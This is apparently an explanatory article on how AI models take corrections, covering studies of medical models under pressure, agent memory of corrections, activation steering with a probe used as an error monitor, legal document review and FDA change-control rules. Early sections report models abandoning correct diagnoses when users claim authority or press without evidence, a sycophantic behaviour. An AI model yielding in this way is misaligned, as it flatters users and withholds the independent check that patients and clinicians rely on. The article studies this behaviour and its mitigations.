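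The researchers had also turned off the models' reasoning, the text a model can write for itself before it answers. According to *Room to Reconsider*, the balance between yielding to a challenge and self-correction depends on how much a model is allowed to write first, and even an uninformative challenge can help a model find its own mistakes if it has room to reason. The models the researchers tested might therefore do better with reasoning turned on.

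### A wrong correction from a doctor

*ROUNDS* (Fang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the source of advice matters. Seven models diagnosed 1,035 cases using all the clinical evidence, and were then given the same wrong diagnosis from either "experienced clinicians" or medically untrained neighbours. Every model was less accurate after the clinicians' advice, by 4.6 to 38.2 percentage points. The four models with special medical training were the most easily misled on the exam questions.

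The two versions of the advice also differed in wording. When only the description of the source differed, the gap for GPT-5-mini shrank from about 14 points to 7.

It is reasonable to give a doctor's opinion more weight than a neighbour's, because doctors are right more often. Fang and colleagues also tested GPT-5-mini with descriptions of panels of five clinicians who disagreed. In a separate run without any advice, the model was right in about 76% of cases. When the only diagnosis offered was wrong, it was right in 59%. It was right in 62% when one of the five clinicians supported the right diagnosis, and in 90% when four did. The model's responsiveness to clinicians can therefore raise or lower its accuracy, depending on the quality of their advice.

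Rank has an even stronger effect in *When Correct Beliefs Collapse* (Xiao, Tian and colleagues, 2026), which put nine models under pressure for three turns after a right answer, without new evidence. GPT-4o abandoned 16% of its right answers when the user just kept asking it to check, 63% when the user gave a plausible but faulty medical argument, and 96% when the user posed as the chief of medicine. AI Consult in Nairobi also uses GPT-4o, but the clinical officers there edit the record instead of arguing with the model.

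In a hospital, a senior doctor's correction would usually be right, so these experiments overstate how often a model does harm by yielding. But when she is wrong, a model that yields removes the protection of a second opinion. She may also take the model's change of answer as confirmation, the same risk as with the sliders. Showing the model's first answer next to the revised one would at least keep the disagreement visible.

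### Training a model to stand firm

Xiao and colleagues then trained a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, on conversations in which a stronger model kept its correct diagnosis under pressure. Training raised the share of correct answers it kept through all three turns from 1.6% to 99.8%. The researchers also gave the trained model valid clinical evidence against its wrong answers, and compared it with versions trained by two earlier methods, DuET-PD and PBT.

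| Training | Right answers kept under pressure | Wrong answers fixed by valid evidence | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| DuET-PD | 11.2% | 98.0% | 35.7% |
| PBT | 61.4% | 78.4% | 68.4% |
| Xiao and colleagues' method | 99.8% | 59.7% | 90.0% |

The firmest model was the hardest to correct. It still has the best combined score because about three quarters of the initial answers were correct, so firmness counted for most of the score. A hospital's choice of model should depend instead on how often its doctors' corrections are right. By the figures in the table, the PBT model would do better than the firmest one if more than about two thirds of the corrections were right. A specialist who speaks up only when she is sure might well be right more often than that.

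Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, found a similar trade-off outside medicine when they tested four small models on four question datasets. In one case, training a model to resist pressure on fact-checking questions reduced how often it yielded by 33 percentage points, but also reduced how often it accepted real evidence by about 50 points. Training models both to resist pressure and to accept evidence helped, but failed to improve both behaviours in 7 of the 16 combinations of model and dataset. Ma and colleagues traced yielding to pressure and accepting evidence to largely overlapping parts of the networks, which would explain why it is hard to suppress one without the other.

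They also found that wording affected how well the models used good evidence. All four corrected fewer of their wrong answers when a reference note began with "I think" than when the user presented it as a reference. One model corrected 54% of its wrong answers with the "I think" wording, compared with 61% without it. A doctor who wants to correct such a model may therefore get better results by pasting in the laboratory report than by stating her conclusion.

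### Corrections stored in memory

A correction typed into a conversation usually affects only that conversation. To make it last, a developer can save it outside the model and let the model look it up later. Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem (2026) tested this in *Learning on the Job* with *agents*, language models that use tools such as databases to carry out tasks. All three work for The Memory Company, which makes Spark, the memory system used in the study.

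The agents handled 97 customer-service tasks for a simulated bank, with another language model playing the customer. They could search about 700 policy documents that contained the bank's rules. A task counted as solved if the bank's database ended up in the right state. Each agent attempted every task four times, finishing one round of all 97 before starting the next.

The memory worked as follows:

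1. During a task, the agent could search the memory for rules from earlier tasks. The memory was empty at the start.
2. After the task, the agent received feedback. In one condition, which the researchers call *experience*, this was only a verdict of success or failure. In the other, *instruction*, the agent also received the full list of correct actions after each failure.
3. The agent then wrote a short rule of the form "when this happens, do that". If it had failed and had only the verdict, it could record what to avoid but not what to do.

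In a third condition, the agent could still search the policy documents but kept no memory between attempts. The success rates below are averages over all four rounds. "Held" is the chance that an agent that solved a task in one round solved it again in the next.

| Model | Feedback stored | Success rate | Tasks solved at least once | Held |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | none | 6.4% | 13 | – |
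| Mistral Large | verdict only | 10.3% | 16 | 88% |
| Mistral Large | full correction | 17.0% | 32 | 65% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | none | 24.8% | 40 | – |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | full correction | 39.7% | 62 | 83% |

The verdict alone helped, although it can mainly steer an agent away from past failures and towards solutions it has already found. The full correction helped far more. With it, Mistral Large solved 22 of the 84 tasks that the agent without memory never solved. Tablan and colleagues did not test Claude Sonnet 5 with the verdict alone.

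The gains are modest given that the agents had seen the answers. In the fourth round, after each agent had received the correct actions for every task it had failed, Mistral Large solved 23 of the 97 tasks and Claude Sonnet 5 solved 48. To use a stored rule, an agent has to search for it, recognise that it applies, and carry it out. With full corrections, Mistral Large also failed about a third of the tasks it had solved in the previous round.

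The agents attempted the same tasks four times, so the memory might just have stored answers. Tablan and colleagues reply that the rules describe situations, that the customer's wording changed each time, and that each model improved when it read the other's memory. Mistral Large reached 28.9% with Claude Sonnet 5's rules, more than with its own. This shows that another model can use the rules, but not that they help with new kinds of tasks. The first round is more informative on that question. Late in that round, the memory already held rules from most of the other tasks, but agents with memory solved only slightly more tasks than those without it (9 compared with 6 for Mistral Large, and 26 compared with 22 for Claude Sonnet 5). The researchers think the tasks had too little in common for lessons to carry over.

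The feedback was error-free by design, because the program that checked the database also supplied the verdicts and corrections. Tablan and colleagues acknowledge that real feedback can be late, missing or wrong, but they exclude such feedback from the study. They say other parts of Spark handle it, for example by ranking rules by how much trust they have earned. They report no test with wrong feedback.

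That gap matters because the agent's instructions protect stored corrections. The agent must never contradict or weaken a "verified rule", and if it disagrees, it may only save a separate note. This prevents the agent from reasoning its way to rejecting a good rule, but it would also protect a bad one. If a senior lawyer gave a mistaken ruling, it might stay in memory despite later failures, and it could spread to every model that shares the memory. However, a person can read a written rule and delete it, which is much easier than undoing a change to a network's weights.

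### Editing a model's internal states

Developers can also try to correct a language model's answer by changing its *internal states*, the thousands of numbers that each layer produces as the model processes a text. If developers can tell from these numbers that a patient is in danger, but the model's answer doesn't mention the danger, changing the numbers might make the answer mention it.

*Interpretability without actionability* (Basu, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested this idea on 400 short patient messages and case descriptions. A physician wrote 200 of them, and the other 200 were real messages from patients in Medicaid, the American health insurance programme for people with low incomes. Three physicians determined that 144 of the 400 contained a hazard, such as a dangerous drug interaction or a risk of suicide. The general-purpose model Qwen 2.5 7B recommended urgent action for 65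 of the 144. Steerling-8B, a language model with 33,732 built-in medical concepts, did so for 51.

The researchers then trained a probe on Qwen's internal states, as others had done to read knee findings from a network. The probe separated hazardous from harmless cases almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.98.

They tried four ways of editing the internal states:

- *Concept steering* set the 20 Steerling concepts most closely linked to the type of hazard to chosen values.
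- *Feature steering* used a second network, a sparse autoencoder, to re-express the states of one of Qwen's layers as 16,384 features. It then raised the 20 features most closely linked to hazards.
- *Activation patching* and *truthfulness-vector steering* did nearly the same thing at neighbouring layers of Qwen. Both took the average state for hazards that Qwen had caught, subtracted the average state for hazards it had missed, and scaled the difference to a standard length, d. While the model wrote its answer, they replaced its state h with h + α × d, where α sets the strength of the push.

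The table gives the strongest result for each method, with random changes to Steerling's concepts for comparison. The Steerling rows cover only the cases written by the physician.

| Edit | Missed hazards fixed | Caught hazards lost |
|---|---|---|
| Concept steering (Steerling) | 17 of 85 | 25 of 47 |
| Random concepts (Steerling) | 26 of 85 | 29 of 47 |
| Feature steering (Qwen) | 0 of 79 | 0 of 65 |
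| Activation patching, α = 5 (Qwen) | 16 of 79 | 5 of 65 |
| Truthfulness vector, α = 10 (Qwen) | 19 of 79 | 4 of 65 |

Concept steering did no better than changing concepts at random. Its listed result came from switching the hazard concepts off, which should have made the model miss more hazards, so the edits were probably just disturbing the model. Almost all of Steerling's concept values were close to zero, and Basu and colleagues conclude that the concepts contributed little to its answers. In the knee model, by contrast, the grade depends only on the concepts.

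Feature steering changed no answers, perhaps because later layers compensated for the edit. The truthfulness vector did best, with a net gain of 15 detected hazards, but it left 60 of the 79 missed hazards unfixed. At the lower strength of α = 1, it fixed five misses but caused five new ones, while a push in a random direction fixed seven and caused seven. These counts exclude any harmless messages that the edited models newly treated as hazards.

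Basu and colleagues suggest that training might work where editing fails. The chest X-ray network from Laguna and colleagues is consistent with this, because correcting its internal numbers helped only after Laguna's team had adjusted its remaining layers. Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026) add in *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* that rewording the instructions or retraining the model often works better than steering its internal states. They also note that most such methods require access to a model's weights, which the makers of the most capable models often keep private.

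### How much the probe really found

Basu and colleagues overstate the gap between what Qwen "knows" and what it does, which they put at 53 points. They subtract the share of hazards that Qwen caught, 45%, from the probe's AUROC, 98%, which is a different kind of measure. They also used a keyword search to identify urgent answers, and it missed phrases such as "contact the patient's healthcare provider". When the answers were scored with a better search, Qwen caught 73% of the hazards.

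The probe's task may have been easier than it seems. The physician had written 132 of the 144 hazardous cases but only 68 of the 256 harmless ones, so a probe that could only tell the physician's writing from real patients' messages would reach an AUROC of about 0.83. The probe reached 0.96 at the first of Qwen's 28 layers, before the model had processed the text much, so vocabulary and style may explain much of its success. Unlike Qwen, the probe had also been trained on labelled cases from the same collection.

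### From a failed correction to a referral

The probe can be useful even if it detects little more than the wording. Basu and colleagues suggest running it alongside the model as an independent monitor that flags likely errors for a person to review. If the probe indicates a hazard and the model's answer recommends nothing urgent, the case would go to a nurse or physician. Using the probe to defer cases when correction fails fits Zhu's proposal to correct the errors that a small change can fix and defer the rest.

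Qwen gave no urgent advice on 179 of the 200 real messages, including 9 with hazards. If a probe flagged 90% of those 9 and 5% of the other 170, staff would have to read about 17 messages instead of 179, and about half of the 17 would have hazards. These rates are illustrative. The real messages included only 12 with hazards, too few to show how well the probe would work in a clinic.

Referral is also safer than editing when the monitor is wrong. A false flag takes up a few minutes of someone's time, and a hazard the probe overlooks is handled as it would have been without referral. Truthfulness-vector steering, the best edit, made the model miss four hazards it had already caught.

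## Legal document review by models that learn from lawyers' rulings

Lawyers in large American lawsuits have been training models on their own rulings for more than a decade, which makes document review the most established use of lasting corrections.

Before a civil trial in the United States, each side can demand documents from the other, a process called *discovery*. The side that receives a demand must make a reasonable search of its emails, chats and files and *produce* (hand over) the documents that match, which lawyers call *responsive*. It may hold back responsive documents that are *privileged*, such as a manager's confidential request for advice from the company's lawyer.

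Legal document review can involve huge volumes of files. In a case against LinkedIn, two people's files came to about 800 gigabytes, according to ComplexDiscovery's *Federal magistrate judge treats LinkedIn's Relativity aiR workflow as TAR*. Law firms usually give the first reading to teams of junior lawyers and use software to reduce the amount they have to read. Lawyers call this use of software *technology-assisted review*, or TAR.

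Arnold & Porter's *Generative AI for Privilege Review* (2026) reports that many lawyers still check for privilege one document at a time, because technology-assisted review (TAR) has been less effective at finding privileged documents than responsive ones. One review can therefore combine both arrangements, with a model learning from lawyers' rulings on responsiveness and people deciding every question of privilege.

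### Rank, read, retrain

Continuous active learning works as follows:

1. A lawyer runs a keyword search. Reviewers read some of the results and mark each document responsive or not.
2. A program trains a model on these rulings and uses it to score every unread document.
3. Reviewers read the documents with the highest scores and rule on them.
4. The program adds the new rulings to the old ones, retrains the model and scores the remaining documents again.
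5. The team repeats steps 3 and 4 until it has found enough.
6. Lawyers read a random sample of the documents that nobody has read, to estimate how many responsive ones the review missed.

Suppose a company has to produce documents about suspicious orders of painkillers, and its staff wrote about "the Tampa problem" without using the word "suspicious". A keyword search for that word misses most of those emails. But once reviewers have marked a few of them responsive, the model gives more weight to "Tampa", and similar emails can move up the reviewers' list within minutes.

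The model can be much simpler than a neural network. Gordon Cormack, a computer scientist, and Maura Grossman, a lawyer, cut each document into overlapping fragments of four characters. Their model gives each fragment a weight and scores a document by adding up the weights of its fragments. A larger model would learn from rulings in the same way.

Under deferral, people get the cases they are expected to judge better than the model, whereas in continuous active learning they review the documents the model ranks as most likely to be responsive and leave the lowest-ranked ones unread. The MASAI trial divided the work similarly, assigning the mammograms with the highest scores to two radiologists.

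### The 2014 comparison

*Evaluation of Machine-Learning Protocols for Technology-Assisted Review in Electronic Discovery* (Cormack and Grossman, 2014) compared continuous active learning with the two methods most commercial software then used. In *simple passive learning*, people train the model on documents chosen at random or by the operator, then read whatever the trained model selects. In *simple active learning*, lawyers rule on the documents the model is least certain about. When they think it has learned enough, they stop training it and read the documents it ranks highest.

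The researchers simulated eight reviews, four from a research contest and four from real legal matters, with 293,549 to 1,118,116 documents in each collection. Whenever a method needed a ruling, the program looked up what a past reviewer had decided, so the rulings included that reviewer's mistakes. In the contest tasks, the reviewers missed 10% to 16% of the responsive documents. In two of the real matters, more than half of the documents they marked responsive were not responsive by the final standard.

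Continuous active learning required less reading than simple passive learning to find 75% of the responsive documents in all eight reviews. If the two methods were equally good, there would be a 1 in 256 chance of this result. Training on random documents is inefficient because responsive documents are rare. In one collection, 0.25% of documents were responsive, so a random sample of 1,000 would contain two or three. A keyword search of the same collection returned results that were 3.4% responsive, or about 34 in 1,000.

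Simple active learning came closer, but it matched continuous active learning only if the lawyers stopped training at exactly the right moment, which they could have identified only in hindsight. Documents that confuse the model help improve it, but the aim in discovery is to find the responsive documents in one collection. Lawyers who read from the top of the list find these from the start, and their rulings also train the model.

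For the four real matters, the "correct" answers were the documents that the company finally produced after a second round of checks on what the first reviewers had passed. A responsive document that a first reviewer had wrongly rejected would usually not be among them, so the experiment could not count it as missed. A 2026 study had the same weakness.

### Deciding when to stop

Responsive documents become harder to find as a review goes on. In the 2014 simulations, reviewers found them quickly until they had about 70% of them, and much more slowly after about 80%. If the last 1,000 documents contained only ten responsive ones, reviewers will have to read at least 100 more, on average, to find each additional one. Whether that is worthwhile is a legal question of *proportionality*, which weighs the cost of more searching against the value of what it might find.

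The final sample measures *elusion*, the share of discarded documents that are responsive. Suppose a company has 100,000 documents. Its reviewers read 20,000 and mark 6,000 responsive. They then sample 2,400 of the 80,000 unread documents and find 24 responsive ones, so elusion is 1%. That suggests about 800 missed documents in the whole unread pile, and

recall = found / (found + missed) = 6,000 / 6,800 = 88%

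Recall can also be poor when the elusion rate is low. If the reviewers had found only 400 responsive documents, the same 1% elusion rate would mean a recall of 400 / 1,200, or 33%.

It also matters who reads the sample. ACEDS's *The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution* lists several sources of error, including changes in the reviewers' instructions or the team during the review. The people checking the sample can also be biased by knowing that somebody has already judged every document in it non-responsive.

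### Redgrave's test of a generative tool

A generative tool doesn't need a training set of rulings. Lawyers already write instructions that tell junior reviewers what counts as responsive, and *Beyond the Bar*, an early paper from Relativity and Redgrave Data, tested such instructions as prompts for GPT-4 in a live legal matter. Relativity's current tool, aiR for Review, uses a language model to read each document and return a recommendation with reasons and quotations. If its recommendations are wrong, the lawyer can correct it by rewriting the prompt.

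In June 2026 the law firm Redgrave published a comparison of aiR with a *managed review*, in which a team of junior lawyers used Relativity's active-learning software. Both reviewed 45,004 documents from a public archive of opioid industry records. Keeling writes in *Results Are In* that the researchers deliberately made the test hard. A document was responsive only if it contained evidence about whether the company had complied with federal rules on marketing and controlled substances, so a mention of opioids or sales was not enough.

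In the managed review, 24 people ruled on 34,409 documents in the order the software chose. They ruled on the other 10,595 later, so that the researchers would have a junior reviewer's ruling on every document. Cimplifi's *Supporting a Data Driven Look at AI Accuracy in Document Review* (2026) adds that the reviewers, who worked for Cimplifi, did not know they were part of a study.

A subject expert then read a random sample of 1,000 documents without seeing anyone else's rulings, and marked 73 as responsive. The table compares the two reviews with the expert's rulings on that sample and gives 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

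| | Generative tool | Managed review |
|---|---|---|
| Sample documents selected for production | 224 | 120 |
| Responsive documents found | 64 | 47 |
| Responsive documents missed | 9 | 26 |
| Recall | 87.7% (77.9–94.2) | 64.4% (52.3–75.3) |
| Precision | 28.6% (22.8–35.0) | 39.2% (30.4–48.4) |
| Elusion | 1% | 3% |
| Lawyers' time | 18 hours | 1,123 hours |

The generative tool found more relevant documents than the managed review and took far less human time, but it also selected nearly twice as many documents. Across the whole collection, it would have produced about 10,100 documents, compared with about 5,400 for the managed review.

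Keeling attributes the low precision of both methods partly to the small share of responsive documents. Cormack and Grossman (2026) doubt this explanation in *Comparing GenAI to Machine Learning and Manual Review for eDiscovery*, because the best methods in a 2009 contest reached a precision of 67% to 88% even though responsive documents were rarer still, between 0.3% and 1.5%. The contest tasks involved finding documents that discussed a topic, such as football betting, which is easier than judging compliance with the law. The low precision may therefore be due more to the difficulty of the test than to the rarity of responsive documents.

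### Who has the final say

Cormack and Grossman obtained the data from Redgrave and published a reanalysis in October 2026. Their main objection is that the two reviews ended differently. The managed review produced a document only if the software had brought it to a junior reviewer and the reviewer had agreed that it was responsive. The generative tool's selections counted without any such check. The reanalysis compares both tools under both arrangements:

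| Recall, by the expert's standard | Tool has the final say | Junior reviewers have the final say |
|---|---|---|
| Generative tool | 87.7% | 59.5% |
| Active learning | 97.2% | 64.4% |

The juniors' final check lowered the recall of both tools by a similar proportion. The final recall is

share of responsive documents the tool finds × share of those that the reviewers accept

Final recall is 0.88 × 0.68 = 0.60 for the generative tool and 0.97 × 0.66 = 0.64 for active learning. The juniors rejected about a third of the documents that the expert considered responsive, whichever tool had found them. If these reviewers had made the final decision, even a perfect tool would have achieved a recall of about 66%.

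The 97.2% recall is less impressive than it looks because it seems to count all 34,409 documents that the software brought to the reviewers, about three quarters of the collection. A random selection of that size would have a recall of about 76%. Only about 9% of the 34,409 documents were responsive by the expert's standard. Cormack and Grossman say that using active learning in this way would probably be considered disproportionate because of the cost of the review.

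The managed review that Redgrave tested is a service that clients buy, and its final product left out more than a third of the responsive documents. Keeling's comparison therefore helps a client choose between the two services. But it can't show that a generative model recognises responsive documents better than active learning does, because most of the difference came from what the juniors did afterwards.

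### The check that reported 100%

Before the expert's sample revealed the problem, the managed review had passed its own quality check. Cameron reports in *Gen AI TAR* that the team sampled the documents it had set aside, in the standard way, and estimated its recall at 100%. He attributes the error to how rulings feed back into the system. When a reviewer wrongly rejects a responsive document, the team doesn't produce it, and the software learns from the mistake.

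These effects can be separated using the figures from the reanalysis. If the 97.2% counts every document the software showed the reviewers, then it showed them 71 of the expert's 73 responsive documents. The juniors read those 71 and rejected 24. Bad training can therefore account for at most two of the 26 missing documents, although it may also have made the ranking less efficient, so that the team had to read more.

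A sample of unread documents can show only what the ranking missed. In this review the ranking missed almost nothing, so an estimate near 100% was roughly right for the software but far too high for the review as a whole. Finding the other 24 required a sample like the expert's, which included documents the juniors had already rejected and was read by someone who didn't know their rulings.

### Learning more than the teachers agree on

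Cormack and Grossman also trained their own model, using a version of their method called *scalable continuous active learning*. The model learned from the juniors' rulings on only 2,000 documents, none of them in the expert's sample, and then classified the rest by itself.

To compare it with the reviewers, they used *overlap*, the number of documents that both of two judges mark responsive divided by the number that at least one of them does. In the expert's sample, the managed review selected 120 documents and the expert 73, with 47 in common, so

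overlap = 47 / (120 + 73 − 47) = 47 / 146 = 0.32

The next table gives each method's overlap with the expert. The generative tool has two rows because it sorts documents into several categories, and a lawyer can decide whether "marginal" ones count as responsive. Redgrave's 87.7% recall includes them.

| Compared with the expert | Overlap |
|---|---|
| Generative tool, without marginal documents | 0.421 |
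| Model trained on 2,000 junior rulings | 0.361 |
| Junior reviewers | 0.322 |
| Generative tool, with marginal documents | 0.275 |

The trained model agreed with the expert more than its teachers did. This can happen when the teachers are inconsistent. Suppose a collection contains 100 very similar emails, all responsive by the expert's standard, and tired or hurried junior lawyers accept 66 of them more or less at random. If the juniors have the final say, the company produces 66. A model might be trained on 20 of their rulings, 13 of them acceptances. It can't distinguish the accepted emails from the rejected ones, so it gives all 100 a score of about 0.65. With a threshold of 0.5, it selects all 100, including the 34 that the juniors would have missed.

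The same averaging can also remove mistaken acceptances. If the juniors wrongly accept 20 out of 100 similar newsletters, the model scores each one at about 0.2 and selects none.

When junior lawyers' rulings are used to make a lasting correction to a model, averaging partly cancels their random errors, but a misunderstanding they share spreads to every similar document. If most of them think a certain kind of sales report falls outside the request, the model learns to reject every such report, including the few that a more careful reviewer would have accepted.

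The improvement over the teachers in the Redgrave data is small and could be due to chance, because the gap between 0.361 and 0.322 is about as large as the standard error of either figure. Cormack and Grossman say, however, that it agrees with their earlier results. The evidence that the juniors' final check removes responsive documents is much stronger, because it rests on about 24 documents out of 73.

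### The price of dropping the human check

The juniors' check removed some responsive documents, but it also removed most of the irrelevant ones. Precision rose from about 9% among all the documents the software retrieved for them to 39% among those they accepted. Without a check, someone later in the review has to deal with the extra irrelevant documents.

The generative tool would have produced about 4,700 more documents than the managed review. The juniors read 30 to 40 documents an hour, depending on whether their recorded time includes the 10,595 documents they read later. At that pace, reading the extra documents would take 120 to 150 hours. Some of this work might fall on the company's own lawyers, who still have to look for privileged material, and some on the opponent. Having juniors check all of the tool's roughly 10,100 selections would take 250 to 330 hours, and they would probably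 reject a third of the responsive ones.

A company can also choose a stricter threshold. The model trained on 2,000 rulings scores every document and estimates how recall and precision change as the threshold moves. Cormack and Grossman argue that the generative tool offers only two practical settings, with or without the marginal documents, and no principled way to choose between them. Their own model came close to matching the generative tool at both settings.

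The juniors would have needed about 50 to 65 hours to make the 2,000 rulings for training that model, compared with 18 hours of a lawyer's time for the generative tool. But the trained model runs on an ordinary computer. Converting the documents to numbers takes less than an hour, and training and running the model then takes eight seconds. Neither method needs much more human work for a bigger collection. In ordinary continuous active learning, by contrast, people read nearly every responsive document, so the work grows with the number of responsive documents.

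Relativity would not tell Cormack and Grossman what it charges once a customer has used up its allowance, so they could not compare costs. Market prices suggest that clients save money with generative review. In Robinson's *Summer 2026 eDiscovery Pricing Survey* (2026), 23 respondents gave per-document prices for both generative review and on-site review by lawyers, and 18 of them put generative review in a lower price band.

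Another option is to have a senior lawyer decide only the documents on which the model and a junior lawyer disagree, such as one that the model scores highly and the junior rejects. This would add deferral to a system that also learns from corrections, and the senior lawyer would review the documents where the juniors are most likely to have made a mistake.

### An expert who changed his mind

Redgrave tried something similar. The expert reviewed again the 151 documents that he had rejected but the generative tool had selected. This time he could see the tool's reasons and quotations. He changed ten rulings to "responsive" and moved six more documents to "borderline".

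Keeling takes this as evidence that the tool can help an expert find what he missed. Cameron is less sure. If the ten changes were right, the expert's first reading had missed 10 of 83 responsive documents, or 12%. If they were wrong, he had let well-written reasons persuade him to reverse correct rulings. There was no second expert to settle the question. Nobody used the tool's reasoning to challenge the documents he had marked responsive, so the test could only add responsive documents that the tool had already found. Counting the ten as responsive would raise the tool's recall from 88% to 89%.

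The expert kept his original ruling on 135 of the 151 documents, so he didn't simply accept the tool's output. Cameron suggests repeating the experiment in both directions, with an independent expert judging each change.

Even experienced reviewers disagree a great deal about what is responsive. Cormack and Grossman collected overlaps from earlier studies:

- When different professional reviewers judged the same documents, the overlap was between 0.16 and 0.35.
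- When one state archivist judged the same documents twice, it was between 0.60 and 0.81, depending on the question.

The juniors and the expert agreed at 0.32, about as well as professionals usually do, so the managed review's 64% recall doesn't show that this team was unusually careless. This level of agreement also means that every recall figure in the study partly measures how closely someone's idea of responsiveness matched one expert's. The lawyer who wrote the prompt may simply have understood the request more as the expert did. The methods could have ranked differently with a different expert.

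Lasting corrections in any field can preserve an expert's mistake. A radiologist can eventually learn from a biopsy whether a reading was right, but no later test shows whether an email was responsive. A law firm can make its model agree with a chosen senior lawyer and check that the lawyer is consistent, but it can't compare either of them with an independent fact.

### Interests on both sides

Everyone in the dispute has something at stake. Relativity sells the generative tool and uses the results in its marketing. Its *Putting Gen AI to the Test* calls the study independent and advertises a 98% reduction in review hours. Redgrave advises clients on discovery. Cimplifi describes itself as neutral but sells document review, including review that uses AI. Cormack and Grossman invented the two methods that do best in their reanalysis. To its credit, Redgrave gave its data to critics who had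 an obvious reason to look for faults.

The evidence also comes from just one legal matter, one team of juniors, one set of prompts and one expert, who found only 73 responsive documents in his sample. The 45,004 documents were not randomly selected from the full collection of 1.4 million. Redgrave has kept its prompts confidential, so nobody else can test how much the result depends on their wording.

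The opioid lawsuits were also famous. A language model's training data may have included many articles about the industry, which would give the model an advantage it wouldn't have in a contract dispute involving an unknown company. A model trained only on the reviewers' rulings lacks this background knowledge, so its results may carry over better to obscure cases.

### What courts require

American courts require a document search to be reasonable, but they don't expect it to find everything. In 2012 Judge Andrew Peck wrote the first opinion approving technology-assisted review, in *Da Silva Moore*. *When the AI Is the Reviewer* (Berman, Ghavi and colleagues, 2026) quotes a 2015 passage in which he described its acceptance as "black letter law", meaning settled law.

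Generative tools took longer to reach the courts. In January 2026, Winston & Strawn's *Guardrails Before Greenlights* reported that no authority had yet declared them reasonable for deciding which documents are responsive. On 30 June, a judge in California issued the first important ruling, in *Schulte v. LinkedIn*. LinkedIn planned to narrow its files with 25 keyword searches and let aiR make the final decision on the remaining 204,444 documents, with people checking samples from each category.

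The plaintiffs wanted LinkedIn to skip the keyword searches and to disclose its elusion estimates, its error rate and the number of people checking the tool. The judge refused all of this. An earlier agreement required the parties to disclose that they were using technology-assisted review, and she held that LinkedIn had done more than enough to comply. The plaintiffs would have had to identify a specific deficiency in what LinkedIn produced to get the error figures.

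In *Court greenlights generative AI for document review*, Peck (2026), now a lawyer in private practice, calls this the first federal decision to accept a generative tool for final decisions. But the plaintiffs never objected to this use, so the judge didn't have to rule on it. Under the decision, opponents will also find it hard to show that something is missing, because only the company has the discarded documents.

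Two days later, another judge in the same district ordered Uber to give its opponent, the Federal Trade Commission, a random sample of 300 training documents that Uber's reviewers had marked non-responsive (eDiscovery Today, *Random Sample of Training Documents Granted by Court*, 2026). The FTC suspected that the reviewers were interpreting its request too narrowly and training Uber's model to do the same. If the sample showed that the training was wrong, the judge could order Uber to retrain the model. He refused to raise the agreed recall target from 75% to 85% because the deadline for production was only 11 days away.

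A sample like this would have exposed the problem in the Redgrave study. By the expert's standard, about 4% of the documents that the juniors read and rejected were responsive, so a sample of 300 would have contained about 11 responsive documents. In total, the responsive documents that the juniors rejected made up a third of everything the company should have produced. A recall target gives little protection if the company's own reviewers decide what counts as responsive. The managed review's internal estimate of 100% would have met either of the targets set in the Uber case.

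Parties can also agree to disclose more than a court would order. eDiscovery Today's *Comprehensive ESI Protocol Includes Hyperlinked Files, Generative AI and More* (2026) describes an agreement that a court approved on 7 July in *James v. Cerebras*. Each side must reveal its prompts and report any change to them within three business days. It must also sample the documents its tool rejects, with a 95% confidence level and a margin of error of two percentage points, which takes about 2,400 documents in a large collection. The parties expect elusion, the share of rejected documents that are in fact relevant, to be at most 3%.

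That ceiling may be too high when responsive documents are rare. The managed review in the Redgrave study had an elusion rate of just under 3%, so it would have met the ceiling even though it missed 36% of the responsive documents. Agreeing on a minimum recall, measured on a sample of all the documents, would protect the requesting side better.

ACEDS's *You Can't Compel What You Didn't Negotiate* (2026) advises parties to ask for such terms at the start of a case, because the plaintiffs in *Schulte* couldn't get similar information from the court later. But on 10 July a federal judge in Washington sided with plaintiffs in a dispute over how much a party should reveal about its review and how it should validate that review, according to eDiscovery Today's *Court Agrees with Plaintiffs* (2026). In Britain, the Competition Appeal Tribunal said in December 2025 that AI was not generally inappropriate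 where it assists human review under rigorous checks. ComplexDiscovery notes that the tribunal did not go as far as letting the tool make the final decision.

Government investigators can ask a company for more than an opponent in a civil case can. Robey-Phillips and Solinger (2026) report in *Generative AI Does Not Eliminate Discovery Burden* that American prosecutors often demand details of a company's review methods and sometimes insist that it run a generative tool before narrowing its files with keywords. They advise companies to record which tool they used, what they decided and how they checked the results.

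Those records may have to include the prompts. Lawyers' instructions to human reviewers are usually confidential, but courts have not settled whether prompts for a review tool get the same protection. Minerva26's *The AI Prompts Your Expert Created Just Became Required Disclosures* (2026) reports a ruling about an expert witness whose team had used AI to choose which documents she would read. The judge held that the prompts had to be disclosed because they were part of the basis for her opinions, but nobody had kept a complete record of them.

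## Rules for medical models that change after approval

The maker of a medical model usually can't retrain it on an expert's correction without asking a regulator, whereas a law firm can retrain its document-review model on a lawyer's ruling within minutes. In the United States, most diagnostic software needs authorisation from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before anyone can sell it. According to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices*, the agency evaluates a device at one point in time and expects it to stay largely the same afterwards. Significant changes generally require another submission. *Who moved my scan?* (Raz, Inbar and colleagues, 2025) reports that many makers avoid this by switching off a model's ability to learn once hospitals start using it.

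The FDA's alternative is the *predetermined change control plan*. The maker describes future changes in its submission and, if the FDA authorises the plan, can make them without seeking approval again. The agency proposed the idea in 2019, and Congress wrote it into law in December 2022.

### What the maker has to specify

The current guidance is FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), issued in August of that year. Like FDA's 2024 version, it divides a plan into three parts:

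1. The *description of modifications* lists each planned change and the reason for it. It also gives the expected frequency of updates, and says whether software or a person puts them into effect and whether every customer gets the same version.
2. The *modification protocol* sets out how the maker will collect data, retrain the model, test it and release it. The maker fixes the pass marks in advance.
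3. The *impact assessment* weighs the benefits and risks of each change by itself and of all the changes together.

Under the 2024 guidance, makers should propose only a few specific changes that they can test. A plan for these changes can cover better performance on the same task, new sources of the same kind of input, or use in a particular group within the approved patient population. It can't change what the device is for. The guidance isn't binding, but a maker that departs from an authorised plan can break the law.

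The FDA illustrates this with hypothetical devices, one that checks chest X-rays for misplaced feeding tubes and another that recommends ventilator settings. The *reference standard* in the last row is what the maker treats as the right answer when testing the software.

| What the maker does | New submission? |
|---|---|
| Retrains the X-ray model and reaches the sensitivity promised in the plan | No |
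| Shows that the model works equally well on more X-ray machines, as planned | No |
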